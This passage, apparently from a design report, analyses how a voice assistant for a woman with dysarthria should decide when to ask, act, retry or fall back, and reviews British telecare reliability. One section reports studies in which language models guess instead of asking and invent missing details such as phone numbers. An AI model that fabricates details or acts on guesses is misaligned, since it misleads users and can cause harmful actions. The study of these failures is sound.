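$e$ is hard to estimate for someone like Ruth, because Alsayegh and Masood did not test one-word answers. Some recent systems ask about the part of a sentence they failed to recognize, and their published examples show that they can transcribe the answer wrongly too. In *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a system asked what the speaker had said before "so we", and transcribed the reply as "For hell yeah, the whistle." In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a user spelled out D-U-N-Z-O and the system still wrote "Zoe", but in another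 example repeated questions cut the word error rate from 41.0% to 2.4%. These selected examples don't show how often each outcome occurs. They also involve open questions, which are harder to answer intelligibly than a choice between two words.

The rule above covers doubt about whether to do one thing, but the doubt can also be between two things, as when the recogniser cannot distinguish "call my sister" from "call my sitter". Calling the wrong person then causes both kinds of loss, because it disturbs the sitter and leaves the sister uncalled. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier reading, the expected loss is $(1-p)(W+M)$ from acting on it and $c + e(W+M)$ from asking. When $c$ is small, asking is better if the assistant is less likely to mishear the answer than it was to misread the request. This version assumes that nobody can correct a wrong call, which makes asking look somewhat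 better than it is.

### Doors and payments

With a door lock, by contrast, acting wrongly is worse than failing to act, because a stranger could walk in. Let $W = 1000$ and $M = 20$, and suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Ruth asked it to unlock the front door. The expected loss is 100 if it unlocks at once, 18 if it does nothing, and 6.9 if it asks first, with $e = 0.05$, so it should ask. It would have to be about 99.8% sure before unlocking without asking.

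With $e = 0.4$, asking has an expected loss of 48.2, and doing nothing has the lowest expected loss. The arithmetic is correct, but doing nothing serves Ruth poorly because she cannot open her own door. A better solution is to make her reply easier to recognise. The household could replace "yes" with a longer phrase that the recogniser rarely confuses with anything else, or add a switch if she can press one. With a specific phrase, most misheard replies would also leave the door locked, which is the less harmful mistake here.

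Payments work similarly, except that $W$ grows with the amount. When the assistant asks the user to confirm a payment, it should name the amount and the recipient. If it misheard "fifteen" as "fifty" and asked only "Are you sure?", the user would say "yes" without knowing about the mistake.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses a similar rule. Under its test instructions, an agent should clear up ambiguity especially before operations that it cannot undo. For simple lookups, it should do so only if a lookup fails. Names and codes need particular care because they are easy to mishear. This is a sensible default, but whether an action is reversible affects only $W$. A call to the sister for help cannot be undone, but at $p = 0.3$ the assistant should still place it without asking.

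### What silence should mean

The assistant may hear nothing after it asks a question. Ruth may be asleep or unable to speak, or she may have answered too quietly to be heard. An assistant that sometimes misses requests will also miss some answers.

LookOut treated silence as a lack of interest, so it apologised and disappeared if the user didn't reply. It waited longer when it inferred that the user probably wanted the service, or when it detected signs of thinking, such as "hmm". Extra time would help people who speak slowly, but giving up afterwards is suitable only when missing a request does little harm, as with LookOut, where the worst consequence was having to open the calendar by hand.

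For a possible call for help, the assistant should treat silence as evidence and update $p$. Let $s_1$ be the probability of silence if Ruth wants help and $s_0$ the probability if she does not. After silence, the probability that she wants help is

$$p' = \frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}.$$

Suppose a radio voice triggered the question while she slept, so she is certain to stay silent if she does not want help ($s_0 = 1$). If she does want help, suppose she manages to answer half the time ($s_1 = 0.5$). Silence then lowers the probability that she wants help from $p = 0.3$ to about $p' = 0.18$. Calling is better than doing nothing whenever $p'$ exceeds $W/(M+W)$, which is about 0.02 here, so the assistant should call. Doing nothing would be better only if silence were more than 21 times as likely when she doesn't want help as when she does.

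If $p$ started at only 0.02, it was already at the threshold, so silence that is even slightly reassuring makes doing nothing the better choice. The assistant should always leave the front door locked if it gets no answer. Because no single rule for silence suits every request, the question should state what the assistant will do if the user doesn't reply. If the assistant says "I'll call your sister unless you say no", Ruth knows that she can stay quiet and still get help.

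### Acting after a delay

The assistant can also use a *cancel window*, a delay before an action during which the user can stop it. To call for help, for example, the assistant announces the call, waits perhaps ten seconds, and places it if nobody objects. A person who needs help then doesn't have to make the speech recogniser understand another word.

The cost of a cancel window depends on two new probabilities. Let $k$ be the chance that a user who does not want the call manages to stop it, and $f$ the chance that something stops a call the user does want. If the delay costs as much as a question, the expected cost is

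$$c + f\,pM + (1-p)(1-k)W.$$

If the user whose replies the assistant reverses 40% of the time cancels 60% of unwanted calls, then with $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.01$ the window has an expected loss of $1 + 3 + 5.6 = 9.6$. The expected loss is 14 for calling at once and 126.6 for asking, so the window is the best option for her.

If $f$ rises above about 2.5%, calling at once becomes better, so the assistant should not accept a groan, a radio voice or a vague "no" in the background as a cancellation. It should also listen for "stop" throughout the window without requiring the wake word, or else $k$ will be lower than the recogniser's accuracy on "stop" suggests. The window must be long enough for Ruth to say "stop", but each extra second delays help that she may need.

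One of Horvitz's principles for designing an automated service is that users should be able to stop it easily. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent support. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model estimate how much an answer would improve what the assistant does, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble. In one experiment on ambiguous questions, simulated users could correct the assistant after it answered. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

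Corrections in that experiment took little effort, and the wrong answers had done no harm. A cancel window lets the user correct actions that are awkward to reverse, because they can object before anything happens. It is still unsuitable for the front door or a large payment. If Ruth misses the announcement or cannot get "stop" across, the assistant goes ahead, which is the more dangerous outcome.

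### Saying "help" three times

Confirmation can also be part of the request. *Android could soon let you trigger Emergency SOS without touching your phone* (Mehta, 2026) reports on unreleased code in Google's Personal Safety app. An animation in the app suggests that a person could start an emergency call by saying "Help" three times. The code also contains the prompts "Say 'yes' to continue" and "Say 'cancel' to dismiss". Google may change or drop the feature before release.

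Requiring the user to say "help" three times reduces false alarms, because a radio is much less likely to produce the word three times in a row than once. But it also makes it harder for people with impaired speech to call for help. If the phone recognises each "help" with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, it catches all three about 86% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, it catches all three only 22% of the time. Errors with the same voice in the same room tend to occur together, so the true figure in the second case would lie somewhere between 22% and 60%. Accepting any two of the three would raise it to about 65% if errors were independent, and would still reject most stray sounds.

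A compulsory "yes" afterwards would require one more word from the person and add little, because three repetitions have already made $p$ high. Mehta also objects to compulsory confirmation, because in some emergencies the person won't be able to give it. The published prompts don't show what happens if the person says neither "yes" nor "cancel". If the phone then places the call, the design is a cancel window, which would meet most of Mehta's objection.

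### Whether the confidence is right for this speaker

All these calculations use $p$, which the assistant has to estimate. Its estimates are useful only if they are well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to its interpretation of each of 100 requests, about 90 of those interpretations will be what the user meant.

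An assistant can pass this test on average but fail it for Ruth. For example, 95% of the requests scored at 0.9 might come from people with typical speech, and the assistant might be right on 92% of them. The other 5% might come from people with dysarthria, and the assistant might be right on only 52% of them. Overall accuracy would be 90%, which matches the score, but the score would be nearly meaningless for people with dysarthria.

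Underconfidence can be worse. Suppose Ruth wants help 30% of the time when the speaker picks up a certain kind of sound, but the assistant puts the probability at only 1%. With $e = 0.4$, an assistant following the rule would do nothing, at an apparent cost of 10. The true expected cost is 300, and Ruth would experience the inaction as a silent failure.

A speech recogniser's score also differs from $p$, because the score concerns which words somebody said and $p$ concerns whether the user wants the action. A clear "call for help" from a television drama should get a high recognition score and a low $p$. Garbled speech at an hour when Ruth never normally talks to the speaker can have a low score and a high $p$.

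One remedy is to learn from the user's corrections. The system that Paek and Horvitz built kept a record of the conversation. If the user repeatedly rejected its guesses, it lowered its confidence in its speech recognition and became less likely to assume that it had identified the user's goal. This would work for Ruth's frequent everyday requests but do little for emergencies, which are too rare to provide much feedback. It also relies on corrections that the assistant can understand.

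### Whether the costs are right

The costs are no easier to know than the probability. In the first example, calling at $p = 0.3$ was slightly better than asking the clear speaker, but asking becomes better if $W$ rises from 20 to 25. For the user with $e = 0.4$, $W$ would have to exceed 288 before asking became better. Calling without asking is therefore a close decision for the clear speaker and an easy one for the other user, even though the assistant is equally unsure of what each of them said.

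$W$ may also increase over time. At $p = 0.3$, seven out of ten calls are unnecessary. If Ruth's sister starts silencing her phone at night because of them, each unnecessary call makes a later real one more likely to fail, so $W$ should include part of $M$.

The harm done by a mistake also depends on the situation. Horvitz gives the example of a rushed user, for whom a missing service does more harm, so the system should act on weaker evidence. Keeping the front door locked normally does Ruth little harm, but if she has called for help and her neighbour is standing outside, it may harm her as much as the missed call would have. A fixed label such as "door: high risk" would then make the assistant cautious when Ruth needs the door opened.

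LookOut let its users rate how bad each outcome would be, or choose the thresholds for asking and acting. Ruth could do the same with a carer's help. She probably couldn't say whether a missed call should count as 1,000 units or 5,000, but she could say whether she would accept seven false calls to her sister for every three real ones.

### Whether language models ask or guess

An assistant built on a language model could in principle notice its own doubt and ask a sensible question, but models vary greatly in whether they do.

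In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that measures both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it does not know. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, uses an updated version to report a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

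Strong models can therefore differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, gave a wrong answer to only about one in 22, and declined most of the rest. But the test does not involve speech, and a model that admits ignorance about history may still be overconfident about what Ruth said.

Studies of ambiguous instructions come closer to her problem, though most involve typed requests and models that have since been replaced. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with necessary information missing and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average around halfway through the work. That would be too late if the assistant had already made a phone call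 or a payment.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier research with similar findings. On one benchmark, all ten models asked too little, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. On another, models tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them, which could lead a voice assistant to call an invented phone number.

Some models ask more often when they have reason to. In an experiment on placing puzzle pieces, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more often when their stated beliefs were spread over more pieces. GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns where the recorded player had chosen the wrong piece, compared with 11.1% of the turns where the player had been right. It still didn't ask on more than three quarters of the turns where a mistake was likely.

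The potential harm from an error seems to have less influence. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested programming agents on vague instructions for managing computer systems. The agents asked more questions when it was less clear which system an instruction meant, but not when the potential damage was greater. The paper's explanation is that danger alone gives the agent no missing fact to ask about. The people in the experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues did respond to higher stakes, but only slightly. An agent that reacts to uncertainty but not to $W$ would ask Ruth about the radio as readily as about the front door.

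Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not fix this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompting made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training a model separately on when to ask and how to phrase the question worked better. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they put the extra effort into improving the answer.

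How often an assistant asks clarifying questions also depends on the software framework around the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) combined five models with four frameworks in 20,160 runs, and the rate of clarifying questions varied more between frameworks than between models. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that one model asked three times as often in one framework as in another, and suggests that the cause was an explicit tool for asking the user. A company could therefore change how often its assistant asks Ruth questions without changing the model, and could do so by accident when it updates the framework.

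This is a reason to calculate the decision separately, as REVOIR does, instead of leaving it to the model's default behavior. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a system that always asked, by about six percentage points. But the simulated users replied in text that the assistant could read without error. For Ruth, the calculation would also need a realistic value of $e$.

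## When to try again after a request was not understood

Suppose Ruth says "Call my sister" and no call goes out. If the assistant did not understand her, retrying means asking her again. If it understood her but the phone service did not respond, it can retry the call without asking her anything.

Assistants often use the same phrase when they haven't understood a request and when a service has failed. In *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023) asked Siri to play a song but made the title unintelligible. Siri answered, "Uh oh, there's a problem. Please, try again." A user who hears that cannot tell whether to speak differently or wait for a service to recover.

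### Ways of asking again

If the assistant missed the last word of Ruth's request, it can ask her to repeat or rephrase the sentence. It can state what it heard and ask only for the rest ("Who should I call?"), or offer choices ("Your sister or your carer?"). It can also tell her what she could say, or ask a different question that serves the same goal, such as "Do you need help right now?"

The best controlled comparison of such methods is more than twenty years old. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005), 46 people, mostly university students and staff, booked conference rooms by phone through a system with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. For one group, the system picked one of ten responses at random whenever it could not interpret what a caller said. A response counted as successful if the system correctly interpreted the caller's next turn.

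| Response | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the booking so far and list possible answers | 58.5% |
| Briefly list possible answers | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and list possible answers | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeat the question in a longer form | 37.7% |
| Say only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
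| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The system used each response only 46 to 90 times, so small differences in success rate mean little. But moving on worked almost twice as often as asking for a repeat. For example, if the system could not tell whether a caller wanted a small or large room, it moved on by suggesting rooms one by one. The measure somewhat overstates the success of moving on, because understanding the answer to a new question does not recover the answer to the old one.

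In the other group, a researcher listened to the calls and chose the response within a second or two. Asking for a repeat then worked 53.0% of the time, presumably because the researcher kept it for problems like a slamming door. Native English speakers completed 85.2% of their tasks in both groups. Non-native speakers, who had twice the word error rate, completed 57.4% when the researcher chose the response and 31.6% when it was chosen at random. Only 12 participants were non-native speakers, and a machine cannot hear what the researcher heard, but the result suggests that the choice of response matters most for the people whose speech a system recognizes least accurately.

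*System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol, 2024), a review of 36 studies, found that users often repeat themselves or change their pitch or volume, and that these are often the least successful repairs. An assistant that tells Ruth to speak up or speak clearly would encourage repairs that tend to fail, and her dysarthria may prevent her from doing either.

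### Whether a repeat can help

Some requests fail no matter how often the user repeats them. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,030 different utterances that a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people had failed to match to a function. Working from transcripts, the researchers judged that users had meant 892 of them for the assistant. The rest were accidental activations and background speech, such as television.

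Of the 892 requests, 103 (12%) asked for something the watch could not do, such as playing a particular song. The useful response to these is to say so at once. Another 731 were clear requests for functions the watch did have, so a second attempt might have worked, although the study did not test this. The remaining 58 were too vague or combined several requests.

Schneider and colleagues propose sorting failures automatically and ignoring speech that seems unintended. Their best classifier for this step recognised 90% of the intended utterances, so it would have ignored one in ten. In those cases, the assistant would notice a failure but give the user no sign of it. If it played a soft tone whenever it ignored speech, Ruth would at least know that the speaker had heard something and not acted on it.

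Some newer systems identify why they missed a word before they ask about it. *Proactive for Uncertainty* uses separate detectors for words obscured by noise and for words that were clear but unfamiliar to the recogniser. A language model then asks the user to repeat the obscured words and to spell or explain the unfamiliar ones. Over three rounds of questions, the word error rate on noisy speech fell from 17.6% to 15.2%, then 13.9%, then 12.1%. On Indian-accented English, it fell from 6.1% to 4.9% in the first round but only to 4.7% by the third.

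Further questions therefore kept helping when the problem was noise, but hardly helped when it was the person's speech. Dysarthria is probably like the second case. These gains are also optimistic estimates, because a language model wrote the users' replies and a clean synthetic voice spoke them. When the researchers gave that voice the original speakers' accents, the improvement on accented speech shrank by about a third.

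*Ask, Don't Guess* trains its detector to predict whether the recogniser would get a word right if the person repeated it in better conditions. A word that sounds like another may still be misrecognised however clearly the person says it. The system asks only for the missing words, and it counts both interruptions and repeated words as penalties. On recordings of meetings, it removed 16% of word errors with roughly five interruptions a minute, using headset recordings in place of users' replies.

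Neither system has faced real users' replies. *ReIn* (2026), which tests language-model agents on ambiguous and unsupported requests, describes recovery from errors as underexplored.

### Repairs that lead to a dead end

Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez tested Siri and Google Assistant in English and Spanish and found that the most common repair, about a quarter of all responses, was to ask for the missing information. For example, when they said "call" followed by an unintelligible name, Siri asked whom they wanted to call. This is a good repair because the user only has to supply a name.

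The researchers then answered such questions with "huh?", as someone who had missed the question might. In English, Siri referred them to Apple's website in seven of ten cases, including when they were trying to make a call. Google Assistant created a reminder called "huh". In Spanish, it gave no response in six of ten cases.

They also summarise an earlier study in which Motta and Quaresma recorded nine cases of an assistant asking the user to do something by hand, such as saving a calendar entry. Motta and Quaresma counted these requests as errors because users consider them a nuisance. Ruth cannot follow an instruction to continue on her phone or go to a website. Alghamdi and colleagues list typing and touchscreens among the ways people get around a failed conversation. Most users can therefore put up with poor spoken repairs, but a user whose only interface is the assistant has no other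 way to continue.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each retry succeeds with probability 0.25, roughly the share of errors that the next attempt fixed in the homes Mahmood and colleagues recorded. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three retries succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.25)^3 \approx 0.58.$$

Now suppose that half of the failed requests can never succeed, perhaps because the recogniser always mistakes a particular name, and that the other half succeed with probability 0.5 on each try. The first retry still works 25% of the time, but the chance of success within three retries is only

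$$0.5\,[1-(1-0.5)^3] \approx 0.44.$$

| Retry | Chance it works, independent | Chance it works, half hopeless | Total success so far, independent | Total success so far, half hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 44% | 38% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 58% | 44% |
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 68% | 47% |

A company that measured only first retries could not tell these situations apart. In the second, the probability that the request belongs to the hopeless half rises from 50% to 67% after one failed retry and to 80% after two. The home recordings look more like the second situation than like independent attempts. When people tried again, the first retry solved 45% of problems, but retries after the third worked only 16% of the time. The 25% figure is lower than 45% because it covers all errors, including failed retries and errors that nobody tried to fix.

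### Changing the method

A request that is hopeless with the assistant's current method may still succeed with another. Suppose half of the sentences that were not understood would fail however often they were repeated. Suppose also that one retry works 25% of the time, and that if it fails, asking a simpler question works half the time, even for the hopeless sentences. Together, the two steps succeed in $1-0.75\times0.5=62.5\%$ of cases, whereas repeating the original sentence could never succeed in more than 50%.

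The simplest change is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you want me to call your sister?" This works if the assistant can guess the request and can tell Ruth's "yes" from her "no", or tell apart the longer phrases she uses instead.

A short fixed list needs even less from Ruth. The assistant reads out "call for help, light, radio, something else", pausing after each item, and she makes a sound when she hears the one she wants. The assistant only has to detect the sound, so a hum or a click of the tongue would do. The list should always be in the same order so she can learn it, and the call for help should come first. At three seconds per item, she would wait about twelve seconds for the fourth.

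A cough could also select an item. A cancel window makes that mistake tolerable when the item is a call to her sister, but a single sound should never unlock the front door.

A switch works without speech. Ruth cannot use her hands, but she may be able to press a large button with her head or foot. If the switch does not use the speaker's microphone, it also works when the microphone is the problem. Someone has to install and test it beforehand, with Ruth in the position she sleeps in.

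### How many times to ask

Each attempt may tire Ruth, which can make her speech harder to recognise. If she is short of breath, speaking uses breath she needs, and in an emergency every exchange delays help.

Repeated failure can also be demoralising. In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) worked with 16 multicultural users who had had bad experiences with voice assistants, and recommend repair messages that take the blame off the user. For example, an assistant could say "I'm having trouble with that" instead of "Please speak clearly", which is no quicker to say.

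Let $r$ be the probability that the next retry works and $c$ its cost to the user. Let $K$ be the expected cost of whatever the assistant will do when it stops asking. Stopping now costs $K$, and one more retry costs $c+(1-r)K$. The retry is therefore worthwhile only if

$$c<rK.$$

Suppose a missed call for help means a loss of 1,000 units, as in the earlier example. If involving another person means a loss of 20 units and works nine times out of ten, then $K=20+0.1\times1000=120$. With the half-hopeless requests, the first three retries are worthwhile if the user loses less than 30, 20 and 12 units on them respectively. Someone who speaks easily might lose 15 units per attempt, mostly through delay, and should get two retries. If Ruth loses 25 units per attempt when she is breathless, she should get only one.

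If nobody is available and the assistant would give up, $K$ is 1,000, and even a fourth retry is worth up to 56 units. A low limit on retries therefore makes sense only if the assistant can do something useful after reaching it.

For everyday requests, a reasonable starting point is asking one open question ("What would you like?") and then going through the short list once. In a possible emergency, the assistant should skip the open question if Ruth is breathless, and it should have a time limit, perhaps 20 seconds from the first sign of trouble. These numbers are guesses that a household should adjust after trying them with the user.

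The limit should include attempts that Ruth starts herself, but the assistant will miss some of those. In *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (Cuadra, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 people asked Alexa simple questions in a laboratory. Alexa did not respond to 92 of 1,147 requests, and did not register that anyone had made them. Ruth may therefore have tried three times before the assistant counts one failure. A camera might not solve this, because people who watched silent videos of the participants' faces could tell an ignored user from an idle one only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

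When the assistant reaches its limit on retries, it should say what it has not done and start the next step, such as handing the request to a person. When Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez kept answering "huh?" to a question about a timer, Google Assistant asked twice more and then said it had cancelled the timer. That is reasonable for a timer, but if the assistant dropped an unclear call for help in the same way, Ruth would get no help.

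### Repeating an operation that failed

Suppose the assistant has understood Ruth's request to reorder her medication and sends the order to the pharmacy. It needs a *timeout*, the longest it will wait for a reply before treating the attempt as failed. If the pharmacy's system normally replies within two seconds, a three-second timeout might be reasonable. A much shorter one would cause needless repeats, and a much longer one would leave Ruth waiting.

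When a service is failing, the assistant should pause before trying again and double the pause each time, for example from one second to two and then four. Engineers call this *exponential backoff*. It gives the service time to recover. A small random variation in the pauses keeps thousands of smart speakers from all trying again at the same moment after an outage.

With a three-second timeout, four attempts and the pauses between them take up to 19 seconds. That is fine for a medication order but probably too long for an emergency call, so the assistant needs a limit on total time as well as on attempts. Only one part of the system should retry. If the speaker, the cloud service and the pharmacy's software each make three attempts, a single order can produce 27 attempts.

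Some failures do not justify trying again. A busy service may recover in a few seconds, but an invalid phone number will still be invalid, so the assistant should correct it or tell Ruth about the problem.

### Preventing a second order

The assistant cannot tell from a timeout whether the order failed. The order may never have reached the pharmacy, or the pharmacy may have accepted it and the confirmation may have been lost. In the second case, repeating the request would order the medication twice.

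The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique number that the assistant attaches to the order. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The process works as follows:

1. The assistant creates the number and stores it with the order before sending anything.
2. It sends the same number with every repeat, even after a restart.
3. The pharmacy's system records the number and the order together, in a single step.
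4. If the number arrives again, the system returns the original result and does not create a second order.

This works only if the pharmacy's system supports it and keeps the numbers longer than the assistant might keep retrying. If the assistant uses a language model, ordinary software should create and store the number, because the model might treat a retry as a new order.

Ruth can accidentally defeat the protection if she hears nothing and asks again, because the assistant may create a new order with a new number. It should therefore check for an unfinished order for the same medication and tell her about it. If she wants a second one, it can ask her to confirm.

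If the system does not support such numbers, the assistant should look up the order before repeating it. If it still cannot tell whether the order went through, it should contact the pharmacist instead of sending another. The danger is greater with a machine that dispenses pills, because a repeated command could release a second dose.

Some commands are safe to repeat if the designer words them properly. "Set the volume to 10" has the same result however often the speaker carries it out, but "turn the volume up" makes it louder each time. "Turn the light off" is safer than "switch the light", which could turn the light back on if repeated.

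Before redialling a phone call, the assistant should check whether the first call is still ringing, has connected or has ended, because a second attempt could interrupt a call that was about to succeed. If it cannot find out and Ruth needs help, it should dial again, because an extra call to her sister does much less harm than no call.

### What the user should hear

Ruth should not have to repeat her request while the assistant retries an operation. Within a second or two, the assistant should show that it understood her, for example by saying, "I'm calling your sister." If the first attempt fails, it can say, "It hasn't connected yet. I'm trying again." During longer waits, a quiet, regular sound would show that it is still working, and the assistant should keep listening for "stop" or a new request.

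The assistant should not say "Your medication is ordered" until the pharmacy confirms it. If the assistant runs out of attempts, it should tell the user whether the order failed or the result is unknown. If the result is unknown, it could say, "I don't know whether the pharmacy got your order. I won't send it again until I've checked." It should then contact the pharmacy itself, since the user can't check the pharmacy's app.

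## What keeps working when the network, the cloud service or the power fails

Retrying helps only if the failed part recovers soon. A storm can cut power for days, and a faulty update can stop an assistant from placing calls until somebody installs another. In either case, Ruth needs simpler functions that don't depend on whatever has failed.

### A ladder of degraded modes

A speaker built for someone like Ruth could lose its functions in four steps. The table sketches a possible design, in which each step depends on fewer things than the one before.

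| Mode | What Ruth can still do | What it needs | What she hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assistant | Everything | Power, microphone, router, broadband, cloud recogniser and language model, valid account | The usual voice |
| Local commands | Switch the light, change the volume, ask what is working | Power, microphone, small recogniser stored on the speaker, lamp that works without the internet | "The internet is down. I can still switch the light and call for help." |
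| Help phrase | Call her sister or a monitoring centre | Battery, microphone, recogniser for one phrase, mobile connection with a working SIM card | "I'm saving the battery. I can only call for help." |
| Siren and lamp | Attract someone nearby | Battery, microphone or switch, person within earshot | "I can't reach anyone by phone. Say 'help' and I'll sound the alarm." |

If only the broadband fails, Ruth can still use the local commands and the help phrase. When the speaker's battery runs low, it turns off the local commands to save the remaining charge for a call. The siren is the last resort because Ruth lives alone and others may not hear it. None of the fallback modes should check her account, because an expired password could then stop the help phrase from working.

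The speaker has to switch to a reduced mode without waiting for Ruth to ask. It could send the cloud service a short test message every minute and switch after three failures in a row. If Ruth calls for help before then and the cloud does not answer within about three seconds, the speaker should call over the mobile network at once. It should return to the full assistant only after the connection has been steady for several minutes, because a weak connection would otherwise cause repeated announcements.

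A recogniser stored on the speaker would be much smaller than the one in the cloud, but it would only have to tell a few phrases apart. For severe dysarthria, small-vocabulary recognisers trained on one person's speech have outperformed general ones, so the help phrase might work better for Ruth than the full assistant does. But without a cloud check on the wake word, the speaker would respond to the radio more often. A cancel window would catch some of those mistakes.

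Ruth also needs to know before an emergency which mode is active. An announcement at 3 a.m. would wake her, so the household might prefer a quiet tone at night and a spoken message in the morning. She should be able to ask "What's working?" at any time, and the speaker should answer without the internet. If the speaker fails completely, somebody else has to notice.

### Batteries and second connections

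A call for help gets through only if every device on its path has power. Internet providers supply some customers with a battery for the router, but it doesn't power a smart speaker plugged into the wall. Older telecare alarms in British homes typically run for 12 to 24 hours on an internal battery, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025), but an alarm that depends on a router with a one-hour battery can call for help only during the first hour of a power cut.

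Ofcom, the British communications regulator, requires phone companies to keep emergency calls working for at least one hour in a power cut for customers who depend on a landline. Some companies provide more. ISPreview's *Openreach Says No BIG BANG in Jan 2027* (2026) reports that Zen Internet's free battery powers the router and fibre equipment for about eight hours.

A battery's running time is its stored energy divided by the power that the devices draw. Suppose Ruth's speaker and its mobile connection use 3 watts and her router uses 12. A 36 watt-hour battery would run all of them for $36/15 = 2.4$ hours, or the speaker and mobile connection alone for $36/3 = 12$ hours. If the broadband has failed, powering the router wastes four fifths of the energy. Running only the speaker and mobile connection for a full day would take at least 72 watt-hours, and the battery would need a higher capacity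 when new because it loses capacity as it ages.

*On hold* (Hamblin and Whitfield, 2025), a history of the British telecare changeover, describes the storms of 2021 that left more than a million people without power, some of them for days. After more storms the next year, the phone company BT paused its move to digital lines. The head of its consumer division later admitted that BT had started the move too early.

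A second connection helps if the same fault doesn't disable it too. Many digital telecare alarms contain a SIM card that can use whichever mobile network is strongest at the user's home. But only some mobile masts have backup power, so a long power cut can disable both broadband and mobile. British operators will also switch off their 2G and 3G networks by the end of 2033, and alarms that can use only those networks will stop working. Whoever installs Ruth's speaker should test the mobile signal beside her bed, since it may differ from the signal by the front door.

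### How someone notices a dead device

A *supervision signal* is a short automatic message that the device sends to the monitoring centre at regular intervals. If the messages stop, the centre knows something is wrong, even if the user has noticed nothing. It can then try to reach her another way or send somebody to the house.

The interval between messages affects how long a fault can stay hidden. If the speaker sends a message once a day and the centre reacts to the first one that goes missing, the delay can be up to 24 hours. If it sends one every five minutes and the centre reacts after three in a row go missing, the delay is between 10 and 15 minutes. Waiting for three avoids needless visits. If 1% of these five-minute messages get lost at random, reacting to each loss would cause almost three false alarms per home per day, while three losses in a row would occur about once in ten years.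 False alarms would be more frequent than that in practice, because a weak connection often affects several messages in a row.

A supervision signal proves only that the device has power and a connection. If a carer has accidentally switched off the microphone, the speaker could keep sending the signal as normal. Each signal should therefore include the state of the microphone and battery, the current mode, and the time the speaker last understood a request. If Ruth normally talks to it every morning and it has understood nothing by noon, someone should check.

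Many telecare services rely instead on asking users to test their alarms. The Department of Health and Social Care describes one provider, Progress Lifeline, that does this with automated monthly calls. In recent testing, about 46% of the people called placed a test call, 14% reported a problem with their equipment and 40% did not respond. The last group is the most worrying, because it could include people whose phone line had stopped working. The calls still found faults that nobody had reported, which is much better than waiting for an emergency to reveal them.

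### What changed for British telecare

About two million people in the UK use telecare. Switching their phone lines from analogue to digital is probably the best-documented case of a company replacing some people's only way to call for help.

The traditional alarm has two parts, a pendant with a button and a base unit plugged into the phone line. When the user presses the button, the base unit calls the monitoring centre and identifies itself with a series of tones. An operator then talks to the user through the unit's loudspeaker and calls a relative or an ambulance if necessary. The old copper line carried enough electricity to run a simple corded phone, so people could make calls during a power cut.

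A digital line carries calls as data over broadband. The old base unit can often plug into an adapter on the router, but the router needs mains power or a battery, and the digital line can distort the unit's tones so that the centre cannot interpret the call. Hamblin and Whitfield collected estimates of how often telecare calls fail for this reason, ranging from 2.3% to 11%. In Falkirk in Scotland, 1,200 calls in one month either failed to reach the centre or had poor sound.

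An alarm's reliability depends on its model, the tones it uses, the type of line, the phone company and the equipment at the monitoring centre, so laboratory tests can't settle whether a particular alarm will work. The Department of Health and Social Care therefore tells telecare services to check each user's specific combination.

For years, neither side had the information to do this. Phone companies didn't know which customers had alarms, and telecare services didn't know when those customers' lines would change. The emergency-call rules didn't cover the alarms either, because an alarm calls a monitoring centre rather than 999. When Ofcom consulted on backup power in 2018, the telecare industry body TSA objected that the alarm standard requires 24 hours of backup, and that monitoring centres resolve 95–97% of calls without involving the emergency services. Ofcom kept the one-hour minimum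 and did not extend it to calls to monitoring centres.

### Two deaths and a £23.8 million fine

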